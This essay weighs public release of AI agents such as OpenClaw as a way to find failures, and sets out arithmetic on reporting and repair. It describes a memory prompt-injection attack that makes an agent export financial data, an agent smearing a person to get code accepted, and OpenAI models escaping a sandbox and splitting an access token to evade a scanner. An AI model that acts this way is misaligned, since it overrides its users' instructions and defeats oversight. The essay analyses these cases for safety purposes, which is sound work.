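# Public release as an experiment for learning how AI agents fail

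## What an open agent framework is and what counts as a failure

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Agents fail in ways their developers do not foresee, and the people who build and study them disagree about how best to find those failures. Some argue for learning by public release, in which a developer makes an agent available to anyone, with no cap on the number of users, then watches what goes wrong and fixes it. The main test case is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 and that very large numbers of people adopted within months. Critics answer that the failures harm users and some people who never chose to deal with an agent, and that developers might learn as much from slower methods.

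OpenClaw is an open agent framework, freely downloadable software that turns a language model into an agent working on the user's own machine and accounts. Users give the agent orders through chat apps they already have, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) gives everyday examples from inside the project. An agent can watch an inbox for emails from a child's school and send a Telegram message when homework is due. If a user's brother asks which iPad they bought for their father, the user can tell the agent to find out and reply to him.

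### From a chat message to a command

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) follows a single request through an agent of this type. A user asks in a chat for a spreadsheet of next week's weather forecast. The message first reaches the gateway, the part of the framework that handles incoming communication and filters it by sender. According to OpenClaw's *Security* documentation, most of its chat channels send an unknown sender a pairing code and do not process the message, and group chats generally work only if they are on an approved list.

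Next the runtime, the program at the core of the framework, assembles a text from the request, the chat history, relevant entries from the agent's memory (here, where the user lives) and descriptions of the available tools. A tool is a program with defined inputs. One tool might search the web, another send an email, and another run a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. The runtime then sends the text to the model, which usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

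The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs, and the runtime carries out the call. In the weather example, the first call fetches the forecast. The runtime adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, whose next output may be a command that writes the figures into a file. The runtime executes that command on the user's machine. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps. A reply then goes back through the gateway to the chat. A scheduled task can start the same cycle without anyone sending a message.

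Much of how agents fail follows from this loop. The model receives text from every source together, so the owner's request appears alongside a paragraph from a stranger's web page. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents, including OpenClaw, and found that none deliberately separated trusted from untrusted text. The owner may also see little of what happened between the request and the reply, because the gateway and chat channel settings determine which tool calls and results appear in the conversation.

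The *Case Study* (2026) on deploying OpenClaw from IMDA, Singapore's authority for media and digital technology, explains that the agent by default inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it. It can therefore open any file the user can, including stored passwords and access keys. A sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, would narrow this access, but OpenClaw's documentation states that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the host machine without prompting the user. OpenClaw's maintainers describe their defaults as conservative, while IMDA describes them as permissive. Both descriptions are defensible, because the defaults are fairly strict about who may give the agent an order but loose about what the agent may then do.

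In this kind of software, an agent's memory is mostly a folder of plain text files that the runtime loads at the start of each session. In OpenClaw, one file holds operating rules, another the owner's habits and preferences, and another long-term memories, while a file named SOUL.md sets the agent's personality and the limits of its behaviour, according to *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the runtime condenses older material from time to time, and a mistake in the condensed version can shape what the agent does weeks later. A safety rule in one of these files is only text that the model reads, so later text can override it.

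A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that teaches an agent a task. Users can download skills from public marketplaces such as ClawHub, where anyone may submit one. Some skills include programs, but Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill is generally a description of how to reach a goal, rather than a program that the runtime executes step by step, as is commonly assumed. The model reads the description and produces tool calls, which vary with the task, the surrounding text and the model in use. Two people with the same skill can therefore get different behaviour, which makes a skill hard to vet by reading it or by trying it once.

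### What can be withdrawn and what cannot

So an agent has two main parts with different owners. OpenClaw works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, and with models that run entirely on the user's computer, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues describe in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). A company that hosts a model can retrain it, restrict it or shut it off, and every agent that depends on the model then changes at once, even if their owners do nothing.

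Nobody has that kind of control over the framework. OpenClaw's MIT licence allows anyone to copy, alter and share the code. The maintainers can publish a fix when they find a flaw, but each machine keeps running the old version until somebody updates it, and the maintainers cannot recall copies that other people have changed. Withdrawing a hosted model would not stop the agents either, because their owners could connect them to a different one.

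This follows from the framework being downloadable and need not be true of agents in general. In September 2026, Meta's personal agent Muse was popular. Its designers openly drew on OpenClaw, even for the names of the memory files. 华尔街见闻 reported that Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in the cloud for each user. A company that runs both the model and the framework can repair or stop every copy the same day, and can see far more of what its agents do. OpenClaw stores its data locally and has no central server between user and agent, so its developers learn of a failure mainly when somebody tells them.

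### OpenClaw from November 2025 to August 2026

Steinberger began the project as a weekend's work, a relay for WhatsApp messages, and its code history starts on 25 November 2025. The relay grew into an assistant named Clawdbot. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, raised trademark concerns, and Steinberger renamed the software Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. In the same week the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and humans may only read. The programmer Willison (2026) counted over 114,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub when OpenClaw was two months old, and 196,000 by 15 February. (A star is a user's bookmark, so it measures attention better than use.) That month Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open. The foundation, an American non-profit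 with a full-time staff and OpenAI among its major donors, introduced itself in July 2026. Steinberger was still making the technical decisions. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) puts the project at about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, or separate copies of the code, on 26 August. The number of users is much less certain. The foundation's July announcement mentioned 4.5 million new "claws" every week, but didn't explain what it counted as one or how many remained in use.

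### Four kinds of failure

"The agent failed" can describe very different events, and they call for different repairs. It helps to sort them by where the trouble started.

In the simplest kind of failure, the agent makes a mistake. For example, its owner asks it to clean up a folder and it deletes files the owner wanted. Nobody attacked the agent and the software worked as written, but the model responded badly to the request and the runtime carried out its output. IMDA uses this request as a test case and recommends checking that the agent pauses, shows a preview and waits for approval before it deletes anything.

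An outsider can also hijack the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. IMDA describes a version that works through the agent's memory. The attacker plants one instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and another to export any such collection to an external backup. Each looks like ordinary office advice. When the owner later asks for a financial report, the agent follows both instructions and exports the data.

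Some failures are ordinary software flaws. Weidener and colleagues cite a vulnerability in OpenClaw that let an attacker steal a login token and run commands on the victim's machine after a single click. A better model would not have helped, because the attacker did not need to fool it. Researchers have recorded hundreds of flaws in OpenClaw. The software industry knows how to report and fix this kind of failure better than any other.

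In the fourth kind of failure, the agent pursues its user's goal by means nobody approved. In February 2026, Willison (2026) wrote about an agent that publicly attacked a person's reputation to pressure them into accepting its code into a software project. Since the task was to get the code accepted, a user who checked only whether the task got done might have counted such an episode as a success. This kind of failure can therefore go unnoticed, unlike deleted files, which their owner will eventually miss.

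These kinds of failure overlap. Suppose an outsider uses a malicious email to trick an agent into sending out a password file. The outsider started it, but a framework that denied the agent access to the file would have prevented the loss. For this reason, Pirch and colleagues argue that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component. People also disagree about whether some behaviours are failures of the software. OpenClaw's maintainers call the absence of approval prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" ("UX" is user experience, the way a product works for the person using it). On their view, the owner accepted the risk by running the program. IMDA holds that accepting the risk should be a deliberate decision, and that an owner who overlooked a default setting has not made one. If an agent wipes a disk without asking, it has erred on either view, but the framework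 shares the fault only on IMDA's. Users are divided too, and some complained when the maintainers tightened the restrictions on an agent's workspace.

An incident is a single event in which an agent caused harm or took a seriously unwanted action. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when the owner reads the preview and cancels the deletion in time. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, such as deleting more than the request covered. A near miss can reveal a failure mode as well as an incident can, and without the harm, but only if the owner tells someone about it.

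### When a release is an experiment

People often use "experiment" for any attempt whose outcome they cannot predict. GitHub describes the early OpenClaw as a personal experiment, and IMDA calls it experimental because it had not undergone extensive security testing before its release. In the strict sense, an experiment requires a question fixed in advance, systematic observation, a comparison, and a rule for when to stop.

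In the deleted-files example, researchers might ask whether an approval prompt reduces the number of wanted files that agents delete. To observe this properly, they would record every deletion, including those nobody complained about. They would compare agents with the prompt to agents without it, ideally assigning users at random so that the two groups did not differ in other ways. They would also decide beforehand how much loss would end the trial. IMDA advises companies to set pass and fail criteria before they deploy an agent. A company that follows this advice has a question and a reason to stop, but it may have no comparison group.

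No such question motivated OpenClaw's release. Steinberger has written that his goal when he started exploring AI was to have fun and inspire people. That is a good reason to write software, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to measure. Users and researchers filed thousands of reports and proposed changes, which gave some evidence of how OpenClaw behaved, but no one could observe ordinary use. An owner who wanted to reconstruct a failure might also find the logs gone, because by default OpenClaw wrote them to a temporary directory that the computer clears at every restart.

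Comparing agents is even harder because owners choose their own model, skills and permissions, so when one agent misbehaves and another does not, there are many possible explanations. The software also kept changing. Rudolph counts 106 releases in the 230 days before version 2.0, roughly one every two days, so two reports from the same week could concern different versions. Someone who recorded the version, model and settings for a large sample of users could use this variation to make useful comparisons, but a release does not produce such records by itself.

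OpenClaw had no stopping rule, and it is difficult to see how one would have worked. The maintainers could have stopped publishing new versions, but that would also have stopped the fixes, and the copies already downloaded would have kept running.

A release can still teach us something. One well-documented case of an agent attacking someone's reputation is enough to show that agents can do so, and a control group would add little. Estimating how often they do it requires knowing how many agents had the opportunity but didn't. Testing whether a software change prevents it requires comparing agents with and without the change.

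## The argument for learning by release

A release can teach us something without being an experiment in the strict sense. Supporters of public release go further and hold that it teaches enough to justify the damage it does. They usually make the case in pieces, in a blog post or a remark on social media. Put together, the pieces form an argument with five premises:

1. Tests before release miss important failures.
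2. Wide use finds those failures sooner.
3. What users find reaches people who can fix it.
4. The harm is small for now and falls mostly on volunteers.
5. The lessons carry over to stronger agents.

If tests miss failures that wide use reveals, a release produces knowledge. That knowledge makes agents safer only if somebody acts on it, and the harm from the release is acceptable only if it stays small. The claim about stronger agents makes the argument ambitious. Without it, a release improves only one piece of software, which is a modest benefit for exposing so many people to that software's faults.

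### The maker of OpenClaw and the watchers of Moltbook

Steinberger wrote in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, "Open is how we get to safe at all." He grants that nothing able to run tools and hold passwords is safe by default, but claims that openness makes such software safer faster. Because anyone could inspect OpenClaw, outsiders reported its weaknesses, and companies that had begun to use it helped fix them. NVIDIA lent engineers, Tencent added full-time maintainers, and OpenAI supplied a tool that searches code for flaws. The project fixed login errors, ways around the sandbox, and mistakes in how the software handled approvals. It also began to keep passwords and keys out of the text that the model reads.

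This supports the premise about repair, though it is the account of the developer, Steinberger, who also complicates it. "The security industry rewards disclosure, not repair," he wrote. In *State of the Claw*, a talk he gave when the project was five months old, he explained that reports rarely arrive with a useful fix, that a hurried fix can break the product, and that volunteers alone could not keep up. The maintainers had to inspect every advisory, and they rejected more as invalid than they published. By his account, most of the resulting work guards against threats that arise when several people share an agent, which most users never face. So reports reached people who could act on them, but they were a poor guide to what ordinary users needed. The extra engineers came largely because big companies wanted to use OpenClaw. An equally open agent that attracted less interest would probably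 get much less help with the same flaws.

In early February 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes at length about the dangers of AI, welcomed Moltbook, the social network for agents, as a necessary experiment that would reveal failure modes and weak points. He expected the damage to fall almost entirely on people who had chosen the risk, and compared them to someone who mounts a bazooka on a robot vacuum cleaner and goes on holiday. The economist Samuel Hammond thought the site's security looked bad but was grateful that Moltbook and OpenClaw were drawing attention to such problems "while the stakes are relatively low".

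*Moltbook and the AI Alignment Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about timing. It describes how crypto scams overran Moltbook within days and asks how anyone could keep a community of agents within bounds that people accept. Its author was "really happy" to face this problem while AI is "comparatively weak".

Mowshowitz also wrote that no particular event on Moltbook had surprised him, but he still valued the evidence because expecting something is different from being sure of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), who takes the opposite view of release, argues in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that the trouble with agents was "foreseeable, and foreseen", and points to warnings he published in August 2025, before OpenClaw existed. If both are right, OpenClaw's most conspicuous failures are weak evidence that testing and theory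 miss things. The release did have value in making those failures public and urgent, and the policy writer Dean Ball expected Moltbook's flaws to create an incentive for better security. But a few good cases can be enough for a demonstration, and it does not obviously require hundreds of thousands of people to connect an agent to their email.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI has defended learning from release since before OpenClaw existed. In February 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed deploying weaker systems and learning from them to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means systems generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI wanted society to work out what it wants from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". Hammond used the same words three years later, in a remark that punned on "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing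 systems step by step and using what is learned from their use to improve safeguards. OpenAI also argued that gradual release would give people and institutions time to adapt, a reason that had little to do with finding failures.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI argued that if AI improves continuously, each system resembles the next, so the best way to make the next one safe is to study the current one in use. In that case, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If progress came in a sudden jump, experience with earlier systems would be less useful and caution more important. OpenAI says it reasoned this way when it held back the language model GPT-2. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, objected to this account of the company's history. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the new position favoured releasing a model unless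 somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

OpenAI attached conditions to its version of the argument from the start. In 2023 it promised to "significantly change" the plan if the balance of benefits and risks shifted, and in 2025 it allowed for releasing a model only to trusted users or in constrained settings. In 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, still wrote that "we will learn quickly and course correct", in a set of principles quoted by TechRadar, but the company added more conditions. It published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) in July, after pausing and then restoring internal access to a model built to work alone for long periods. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," OpenAI wrote, and it concluded that a developer must also closely monitor a model in use and be able to step in, suspend it or return to an earlier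 version.

In August OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Altman as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI then gave a small group it could watch access to Astra's full hacking abilities, and made wider access depend on the results. For models of this kind, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* requires safeguards that can quickly detect and contain unauthorised harmful actions, during development as well as after release. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued that the world needs powerful AI for defence, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By November OpenAI was writing far more about the controls around a release than about the release itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*,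 published that month, extended the controls over a model's whole life, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release.

An open framework has almost none of these controls. Steinberger did not choose OpenClaw's users or widen access in steps. His team has since added tools that record what an agent does, but these are for whoever runs the agent, and the maintainers still cannot see what agents are doing across all the machines. Monitoring is also expensive. TechSpot reported an estimate that OpenAI's safeguards use about 20% as much computing power as the models they monitor. A company can cover that cost, but nobody can pay it for every copy of a free program. The maintainers also cannot pause or roll back copies that people have already downloaded.

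Somebody can accept OpenAI's whole case for iterative deployment and still oppose the way OpenClaw was released. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, his reply to OpenAI's 2025 statement, Mowshowitz distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment. He argues that a closed developer can responsibly be far more aggressive because it has better options when something goes wrong. He still welcomed Moltbook, which is consistent with this view because he thought its agents were too weak to do much damage.

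OpenAI's evidence from July also only partly supports the argument for public release. The failures were new and the company's tests had missed them, as the argument predicts. But they were discovered during limited, monitored use by the company's own staff. That is a reason to watch real use closely, but it doesn't show whether many users are needed. A defender of public release can fairly reply that some failures may appear only among the public, because employees of an AI company are unusual users. They do not install skills written by strangers or forget for months that an agent is reading their inbox, and few criminals are trying to rob them through their agents.

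### The case against

In February 2026, *Moltbook isn't an AI zoo. It's an unsecured AI biolab*, published by the news site Transformer, disputed the premise that harm falls only on volunteers. It compares Moltbook to a virology laboratory that studies how to make viruses more dangerous and lets anybody walk in. Visitors endanger themselves, but they can also infect people who never went near the laboratory. One researcher had already shown that hidden instructions could make an agent send its owner's emails to an attacker. Those emails include messages from friends and colleagues, who might not know that an agent was reading them. An attacker who controlled an agent could also use it to send fraudulent messages to everyone its owner knows.

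Transformer conceded that the people harmed so far had mostly set up an agent knowingly, and called this "arguably a valuable lesson in risk-taking". So in February its objection was mainly a forecast, backed by a demonstration and some warnings. The comparison with a virus also overstates how easily the damage spreads, because a stolen inbox endangers other inboxes only if somebody uses it to attack them. But the comparison does identify a real weakness in the argument, which is that owners who accept the risk to their own files cannot consent on behalf of the people they correspond with.

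The word "small" raises another problem, because a release multiplies the uses of an agent, even if each use carries little risk. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, attributes a surge in recorded AI incidents to wider deployment and use, and suggests that current ways of preventing harm may be falling short. Her report covers AI in general and came out a month before OpenClaw, so it can't be used to judge how harmful open agents are. But it does show that total harm can be high even when the rate is low. If a release finds failures faster because more people use the agent, it also exposes more people to each failure in the meantime.

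Security researcher Johann Rehberger worries that companies learn the wrong lesson from release. He calls the problem "normalization of deviance", a phrase he borrows from Diane Vaughan. Willison, who recommended Rehberger's essay in December 2025, explained that organisations that get away with ignoring a safety rule come to treat ignoring it as normal, and that people have partly blamed this habit for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger sees the same thing happening with agents, which usually behave well, so companies relax their oversight and "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

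A month without a security incident may mean that the agent resisted every attack, or that nobody seriously tried to attack it. Thieves have little reason to study a tool until enough people trust it with something worth stealing, so even a long record without incidents among early users can be poor evidence of what later users will face. Wide use is better at exposing mistakes that agents make on their own, because those can happen without an attacker.

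Other critics question whether a developer who is unsure about a system's safety should release it to find out. Mowshowitz finds it strange to "embrace" great uncertainty about a deployment by deploying anyway, especially when nobody can undo it. The argument for release assumes that tests miss important failures, but if they do, the developer has only a limited basis before release for saying that the harm will be small. A supporter can answer that current agents are too weak to do much damage, whatever the tests missed. That answer was reasonable for Moltbook, where agents mostly produced spam, but it becomes less reasonable as people connect more capable models to the same framework.

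MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* applies this objection to the most extreme case. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, but the piece gives its author's views rather than the institute's. If an experiment might kill everyone, the author writes, "we aren't obliged by scientific honor to run the experiment anyway". The objection applies to learning by release as a general rule, since nobody in this debate thinks OpenClaw is such an experiment. A general rule has to include a point at which releases stop. Mowshowitz agrees. At the time of his reply, he supported iterative deployment with proper precautions, but only if developers also used it "to figure out when to stop".

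Marcus thinks that point has already come. On 26 September 2026, after news that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had logged tens of thousands of incidents involving agents, most with no known harm in the real world, he called for "a temporary recall of general-purpose agents until this mess can be sorted out". He argued that companies had pressed on because agents use far more computing than chatbots and so bring in more revenue, and that the US government had done nothing. Less than a month earlier, in an interview with William Brangham (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, he had asked only for mandatory monitoring, safety practices that evolve over time, and criminal liability for firms that ignore them and cause harm. Anthropic's disclosure of further incidents in October hardened his view. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with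 internet access from the market*, compares agents to a car with defective brakes, which the manufacturer should withdraw until it can fix the brakes.

The comparison with a car recall works well for an agent that a company hosts, since the company can switch it off for everyone and switch it back on after a repair. It doesn't fit OpenClaw well, because nobody has a list of OpenClaw's users the way a carmaker can trace most of its cars, and an owner can run the agent with a model on their own computer. A recall would therefore remove the agents that somebody controls and leave many of the others running.

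A recall from the market would also not have prevented some of the incidents that prompted calls for one. Marcus (2026), in *Pause OpenAI, now*, notes that one of the best known, involving the AI company Hugging Face, happened during OpenAI's own testing, with some protections switched off. Anthropic likewise traced the cases it disclosed in October to its evaluations and internal use. These incidents weaken the case for a recall, and they also weaken the assumption of many critics of public release that a laboratory is a safe place to study agents.

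### Do the lessons carry over to stronger agents?

Two of the premises are in tension. Harm is small now because agents are weak, but the weaker an agent is, the less it resembles the agents that people most want to learn about.

The lessons most likely to last concern what an agent can reach. Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. An attacker who can plant text in front of an agent with all three may be able to make it hand over the data. This risk exists whatever model the agent uses, and an agent that cannot read a password file cannot leak it, however capable it is. Steinberger agrees that the danger comes with powerful agents in general. His advice, which does not assume a weak model, is to give each agent one trusted owner, separate the credentials of different groups,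 and put any shared agent in a sandbox.

The habits of reporting and repair that a project develops with one model should also help it handle the next, even if that model fails in new ways. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote down which behaviour they intend and which counts as a flaw, to sort reports faster. They also scripted their releases, so that an update no longer depended on one person.

Other lessons depend on how hard the agent tries. The clearest evidence is in OpenAI's account from July. When a sandbox blocked earlier models, they stopped and went back to the user, while the new model often kept looking for a way out. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit on GitHub. It spent an hour searching for a flaw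 in the sandbox, found one, and submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up at that step. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and built on it.

The sandbox had a flaw that the earlier models never searched long enough to find. Anyone who had studied those models would have seen the sandbox hold every time and might have concluded that it was secure. If each attempt to get out had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an agent that gave up after three attempts would get out in about 0.3% of tasks, while one that made a thousand attempts would get out of the same sandbox in about 63%. Rehberger's warning about quiet periods applies even without an attacker, because a safeguard can look strong when nothing has tested it persistently.

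A persistent model can also get past a safeguard that checks one action at a time. In another case from OpenAI's account, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never checked the whole token. Each step could look harmless by itself. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session.

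Some failures arise only when agents work for a long time. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Releasing agents that stop after a few minutes would reveal little about this problem, however many people used them.

Supervision methods that work on weak agents may work less well on stronger ones. In the split-token case, the model stated openly, both to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner, which suggests that reading an agent's reasoning is a good way to catch it. But Marcus pointed out in September that, by OpenAI's own data, the newly released Astra's reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor, particularly for destructive actions. Mowshowitz adds that several layers of protection may fail together, since the skills that get an agent past one layer mostly help it past the others. Experience with weak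 agents could make the layers look more independent than they are.

Stronger models may also avoid some old failures. Steinberger says they have become better at resisting instructions hidden in a web page or an email, provided the software marks that content as untrusted, although an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. If he is right, part of what people learned about prompt injection in early 2026 will become obsolete because models have improved.

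OpenAI meant its theory of continuous progress to settle whether lessons carry over from one model to the next, but it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Mowshowitz rejects the theory and expects phase changes, points at which precautions that used to work stop working. The MIRI reply argues that continuity would not help much anyway, because a change can be predictable and still be unmanageable. The sandbox example suggests how both sides could be describing the same events. The number of attempts an agent makes may grow smoothly from one model to the next, but somebody relying on the sandbox would still find that a safeguard that worked last year now fails.

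Lessons from an agent's failures seem to carry over when the agent changes only a little. OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had observed, and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved better in use. When it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were minor. This evidence comes from one company's model, which was repaired and tried again within weeks. It supports watching each generation of agents closely, but it is much weaker evidence that a mass release of one generation prepares anyone for an agent several generations later.

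The proposals in the LessWrong post have the same limit. Its author suggests charging a fee for each identity to keep scammers off a network for agents. For much stronger agents, the author proposes compulsory insurance, but admits that this works only if the insurer is significantly more intelligent than the agent it insures. The problem Moltbook revealed will probably persist as agents improve, but an identity fee may stop being an adequate remedy.

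People's habits, including bad ones, also carry over to stronger models. Demand for OpenClaw kept growing through a week of headlines about its security, according to Transformer. An owner who has let a weak agent act without approval for a year and lost nothing has little reason to change that setting when the same software gets a stronger model.

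## How fast wide use exposes a failure, and at what cost

Supporters of release say that wide use exposes failures sooner and that the harm stays small. Simple arithmetic connects the two claims, using three numbers for each failure mode. Let n be the number of tasks that all copies of an agent carry out in a day, p the probability that the failure occurs in any one task, and r the reporting probability, which is the chance that somebody notices an occurrence and reports it to a person who can fix it.

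### From a task to a report

Suppose an agent that tidies folders sometimes deletes a file its owner wanted. If users give it n tasks a day and each has a probability p of causing such a loss, there are np losses a day on average. If users report a fraction r of them, there are npr reports a day on average. When tasks are independent, the average wait for a first report is 1/(npr) days, so doubling the number of daily tasks halves the wait.

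If each loss has an independent probability r of being reported, an average of 1/r people lose a file by the time the developer first hears of one, regardless of n. If one owner in a hundred reports a lost file, that average is a hundred people, whether the first report takes a week or ten years.

The developer then has to write a repair, and users have to install it. If this takes T days, the failure occurs another npT times on average. The average total number of failures is therefore 1/r + npT, which grows with the number of users only because of the repair delay.

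Engineers who test safety-critical software can also shorten the wait for a failure by running more copies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that fails about once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, for the same total running time.

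### Three ways to look for the same failure

The table shows the arithmetic for a failure that occurs once in a million tasks. The figures are illustrative, not measurements of OpenClaw or any other agent.

| | Tasks a day | Reporting probability | Days to repair | Average wait for a first report | Average occurrences until repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 2,000,000 | 1% | 30 | 50 days | about 160 |
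| Monitored pilot | 20,000 | 50% | 5 | 100 days | about 2 |
| Laboratory | 1,000 | 100% | hardly matters | 1,000 days | about 1 |

In the public release, the failure happens twice a day. It occurs about 100 times before the developer hears of it, and 60 more times during the repair. The pilot runs a hundredth as many tasks but takes only twice as long to reveal the failure, because its staff catch half of the occurrences. Laboratory testing would catch every occurrence, but the failure would take almost three years to appear once.

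Release therefore exposes the failure 50 days sooner than the pilot, but with nearly 160 more occurrences. That tradeoff may be acceptable if the failure is a misfiled email and terrible if it is an emptied bank account. The calculation also counts every occurrence equally, although a failure in a laboratory may destroy only dummy files if the sandbox contains it.

Changing scale separately from reporting and repair shows the effect of each. Suppose the public release kept its 2 million daily tasks but had the pilot's reporting and repair. The first report would arrive after one day, and the failure would occur about 12 times in all. Now suppose the pilot kept its size but had the public release's poor reporting and slow repair. The first report would take 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, and about a hundred participants would suffer the failure by then. A small trial that nobody watches closely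 is therefore very slow and not much safer. Scale exposes the failure sooner, while better reporting and faster repair reduce the harm.

At large scale, repair soon becomes the bottleneck. If the public reported 10% of occurrences instead of 1%, the total would fall from 160 to 70, and 60 of those would come from the repair delay. OpenClaw's repair times have varied a lot. Its maintainers published a new version about every two days on average. But they stopped updates for nearly seven weeks before version 2.0 because the project had outgrown its architecture and release process, according to 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026). A failure that occurred twice a day could have happened almost a hundred times during that pause.

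These figures are averages, and the actual wait can be much longer. With a reporting probability of 1%, there is a one-in-twenty chance that nearly 300 occurrences pass without a report. One report may also not be enough to prompt a repair. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the security researcher Ross Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed faults in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. If the developer in the public release waited for eight reports, it would start the repair after an average of 400 days and 800 occurrences.

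Anderson also describes when a company should move from paid testers to outside users. Paid testers find fewer flaws over time, so each flaw costs more to find. At some point, removing flaws this way may cost more than the damage the remaining flaws could do in a test release, and the company turns to unpaid outsiders. This reasoning protects users only if the company counts their losses among its costs.

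### What a clean record can show

When a developer hears of no failures, the rule of three can still put an upper bound on p, the probability that a task fails. After m tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/m. This is because the chance of m tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^m, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/m and is lower still for any higher p.

People who monitor medicines use the same rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, was designed to follow 1,250 patients. The paper explains that seeing no liver problems in that group would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. Agents raise a similar difficulty, because people also delete their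 own files by mistake.

A laboratory that runs 1,000 tasks a day for a year without a failure can conclude that p, the chance of failure per task, is probably below about 8 in a million. At 2 million tasks a day, a failure at that rate would occur about 16 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the laboratory would need to run 3 million tasks without a failure, which would take more than eight years.

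Public users run 3 million tasks in a day and a half. But if they report only a fraction r of failures, receiving no reports after m tasks bounds the failure rate at 3/(mr). With r at 1%, reaching a bound of one in a million takes 300 million tasks, or 150 days. That is still twenty times faster than the laboratory, which is a real advantage of release, but the calculation depends on knowing r. If people actually report one failure in a thousand, the same lack of reports is compatible with a failure ten times as common.

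*Missing data as data* uses burglaries to illustrate the problem. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary is probably rare there, but the same result from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. For medicines, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Reports of agent failures call for the same caution, since an owner is much more likely to notice a missing file than a leaked one.

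A clean record is also weaker evidence of future reliability than people tend to assume. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, then, a failure within the next 1,000 is as likely as not. To expect an even chance of a million clean hours, the observer must either have watched a million or have other strong reasons to trust the program.

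Littlewood and Strigini had aircraft and nuclear reactors in mind, for which engineers may want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Nobody requires an agent that sorts email to be that reliable. But a popular agent runs so many tasks that even rare failures happen every week, and some users have given it access to their money.

All these calculations assume that future tasks resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* makes some allowance for this by showing how to estimate a bound when the mix of tasks in use differs from the mix in testing. But nobody has a good record of either mix for OpenClaw.

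Public release not only runs an agent on more tasks but also tests it on what users actually do. Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, then show several flaws as soon as somebody else tries it. A large group of testers is more likely to resemble the eventual users.

### The many faults that almost never show

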